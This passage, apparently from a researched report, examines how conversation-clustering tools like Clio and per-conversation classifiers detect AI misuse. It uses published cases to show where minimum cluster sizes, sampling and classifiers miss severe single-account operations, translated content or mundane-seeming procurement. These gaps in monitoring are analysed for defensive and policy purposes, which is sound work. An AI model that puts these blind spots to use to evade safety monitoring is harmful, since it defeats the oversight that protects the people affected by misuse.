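Clio may help with rare behaviour indirectly, by revealing weaknesses in the classifiers that check individual conversations. Anthropic compared Clio's concern scores with its classifiers' decisions on a random sample of 500,000 conversations. The two generally agreed across clusters, with a correlation of 0.71. However, the classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. A classifier that misses translated pornography may also miss translated weapons instructions, so engineers who notice the weakness in common conversations can fix it for rare ones too.

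### Severe harm from one account

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates particular people and groups, found many of the most serious known cases. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for misuse related to cyberattacks. It identified these accounts through automated safeguards and the team's investigations.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, then investigated and disrupted it. The attackers, whom Anthropic identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group, used Claude to carry out attacks with a high degree of autonomy. By 2026, Anthropic had seen every class of attacker it investigated adopt the same approach. The case shows how severe misuse can be, but it does not show whether a minimum cluster size would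 have hidden the campaign, which depends on how many accounts the group used and which clusters their conversations would have joined.

Anthropic gave the number of accounts involved in some of the cases it published in September 2026. In one, a consultant in Mali used a single subscription to build surveillance software for the state intelligence service. The system covered about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks and could produce a dossier on any phone number without requiring a court order. By the time Anthropic banned the account, the system was running on local computers, and the ban did not affect it.

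A minimum of two or more accounts per cluster would have withheld any cluster made up only of this person's conversations. If the conversations had joined a larger cluster about telecoms software, its description would probably not have mentioned surveillance. An ordinary run would therefore have been very unlikely to reveal the project, even though the project could affect most of a country's population.

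This table compares the Mali case with three others, using the earlier example's minimum of five accounts:

| Operation | Accounts doing the harmful work | Enough for a five-account minimum? | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance software in Mali | 1 | No | Not disclosed |
| About 70 fake news sites | 1 | No | Investigations into influence operations in the region |
| Software for a swarm of armed drones | 1 | No | Investigations into suspected weapons development |
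| Fabricated political news in Bangladesh | 29 | Yes | Internal investigations |

The fake news sites, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. If each article took one conversation, a 1% sample of traffic would contain about 89 of those conversations, well above a minimum of 50. Only the account minimum would then have withheld the cluster.

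The drone project involved a group with nine accounts, but the group used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. An account minimum applies to each cluster separately, so only one of the nine would have counted toward the minimum for a cluster about the drone software.

In Bangladesh, one person used 29 accounts to produce fabricated news for supporters of a political party. Their software made stories in fixed batches, and the known output amounts to at least 100 batches. If each batch was one conversation, an analysis of all traffic could have found 100 conversations from up to 29 accounts. These would have met minimums of 50 conversations and 5 accounts, and Google's minimum of 10 users, but not OpenAI's minimum of 100 users. A 1% sample would have contained only about one of the conversations, so sampling would have hidden more of this activity than the minimum did.

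An account can also represent many people. In another case, an account used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus, turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Under a minimum based on the number of accounts, all of these customers would count as one.

### How investigators found the severe cases

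A classifier can find a single dangerous conversation because it judges each one separately. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have modified the chikungunya virus, affecting how easily it spreads and escapes the immune system. Staff investigated because the content and a military institute's involvement worried them, and they found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days.

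Some of the other leads came from outside Anthropic. A tip from INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner project, which investigates Russian influence, led Anthropic to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, and information from OpenAI led Anthropic to a campaign in Kenya. For many other cases, Anthropic mentions only "internal investigations" or "internal detections", which could include restricted safety runs.

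Classifiers also miss cases. In two of the biology cases, researchers worked on venoms and toxins largely without interference, because Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices from making known biological weapons. The same research could lead to painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic concluded that for such work it also needs evidence of the user's identity and institution, which conversation analytics with minimum cluster sizes is meant to hide from analysts.

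The hardest cases to detect involve few accounts and ordinary-looking conversations. One user in Moscow used Claude to obtain goods for customers that probably included Russia's government and defence industry, despite European trade controls. The work consisted of price requests, tender documents and searches for suppliers, and Anthropic acknowledges that each request seemed mundane. A single user is too few to form a reported cluster, and no single request contains much that a classifier could flag.

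Published cases cannot show how often Anthropic misses something similar, because the company selects its most notable and novel discoveries and undetected operations go unreported. To estimate how many harmful accounts it misses, an operator could borrow a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose classifiers find 40 harmful accounts in a month, clustering finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. Clustering has then found 30% of the classifiers' accounts. If it finds the same share of all harmful accounts, there are about 100. The two methods together have found 58 of them and missed about 42.

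This estimate assumes that the methods find cases independently. If both tend to find the same obvious cases, the true number missed is higher than the estimate. Even so, a rough lower estimate would be more informative than a list of successes.

### Harm that is rare in share but affects many people

Some harms occur in only a tiny share of an assistant's use but still affect many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

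A minimum would not necessarily suppress groups this large. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 1.1 million messages, the size it had used to study how people use ChatGPT, would contain about 550 such messages. That is far more than any conversation minimum an operator has published.

These messages do not share a topic. One person may mention suicide while asking about debt, and another while discussing a divorce or an exam. If the 550 messages were spread evenly over 185 topics, the number of request clusters in Stanford's study, each topic would have about three, and the cluster descriptions would be about debt, divorce and exams rather than suicide.

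OpenAI avoided this by defining the signs in advance and looking for them in every conversation, so its totals did not depend on clustering. Sharma and colleagues did the same in their January 2026 study of how Claude might distort users' beliefs, values or actions.

Minimums still matter when researchers want to know what kinds of conversations make up a total. At the published rate, Sharma and colleagues' 1.5 million conversations would have included about 250 with severe potential to distort users' actions. If researchers divided these into ten themes of equal size, each would have 25, and a minimum of 50 would suppress them all. The researchers would know how common these conversations were but would have trouble describing them.

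Totals for rare behaviour are also sensitive to false positives. If 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, a classifier as accurate as the one in the earlier screening example would flag about 0.16%. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the figures considerably.

These studies have a privacy advantage over restricted safety runs, because their totals do not have to be traceable to anyone. A company can learn from a total that its model responds badly to people in crisis, and retrain the model, without staff knowing who those people are. But software still has to assess the mental state of everyone in the sample, and some users would object to that even if no person ever saw the result.

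### The argument over two tracks

An operator with a separate track for safety does not need one minimum that suits both publication and the search for misuse. Anthropic plans to raise its account minimums for results it shares with outside researchers. If it searches for misuse without minimums, this change would hide more from the researchers but need not hide more from the staff who can act on what they find.

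Users whose small clusters are harmless lose privacy in a safety run. Staff can't see the cluster of the person who wrote 500 letters about a shared driveway in an ordinary run, but in a safety run they could see it and link it to the account. Suppose a run produces 2,000 clusters that each come from one account, and 10 of them involve serious misuse. Staff who looked through them all would see 199 harmless clusters for each one that involved serious misuse.

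Looking at accounts directly can also bring harmless work under scrutiny. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity that it associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses.

An operator could reduce this exposure by showing staff a small cluster only if its conversations have high concern scores. Staff would then see the toxin maker's conversations but not the driveway letters. However, the scores depend on a model's judgement, and the model would probably give the Moscow buyer's price requests low scores. The operator would have to either miss some cases of that kind or expose many more harmless users to find them.

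Critics of such systems worry less about an employee reading one user's conversation than about how else a company or government could use them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse a tool like Clio "in ways that interfere with privacy or civil liberties". Software that groups millions of conversations by subject and links them to accounts could be used to find dissidents as easily as spammers.

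The September 2026 cases illustrate this worry. A municipal cyber police unit in China used Claude to query a surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. An Iranian unit analysed 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Both units had entirely different aims from Anthropic's, but like Anthropic, they used AI to sort large amounts of text and pick out accounts of interest.

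Anthropic replies that it has built limits into the system and been open about it. Besides restricting access, it says it collects only the data it needs and limits how long it keeps them. Tamkin and colleagues argue that the underlying techniques were already widely available, and that the benefits to society justify using them on conversations if the privacy protections are careful. They also consulted civil-society experts, whose comments led them to test Clio in more languages and explain its privacy protections more clearly. Government access to the data also came up in those discussions.

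These limits protect well against a curious employee looking up a neighbour, but less well against a government that demands the data or a company that changes its policy. In 2024, Anthropic listed Clio's lack of support for analysis by geography as one of its safeguards. The 2026 results for Stanford cover 153 countries. Country totals are unlikely to harm anyone, but the change shows that an operator can drop a limit it set for itself. Anthropic also decides when to tell the authorities what it learns about users.

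Outsiders can do little to check how Anthropic uses the restricted track. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) refers to "allegedly malicious uses" and attributes the findings to the company. Other evidence supports parts of some cases. All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who was behind the operation in the Central African Republic, and Anthropic published lists of websites and accounts that other investigators can examine. In the biology cases, Anthropic withheld the countries, the institutions and some technical details to protect scientists who may have intended no harm. As a result, some of the most alarming claims are among the hardest to check.

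The Imperial College audit does not fill this gap, because the auditors saw only the clusters that Anthropic published for the three research groups. An auditor sworn to confidentiality could examine the safety runs and measure how many of a set of test accounts the runs find. Anthropic could also publish how many single-account clusters its staff opened in a year, how many accounts they then reviewed, and how many they cleared. If staff reviewed 500 accounts and cleared 490, users could judge from those figures how much privacy the company had given up to find the other ten, and the figures would not identify anyone.
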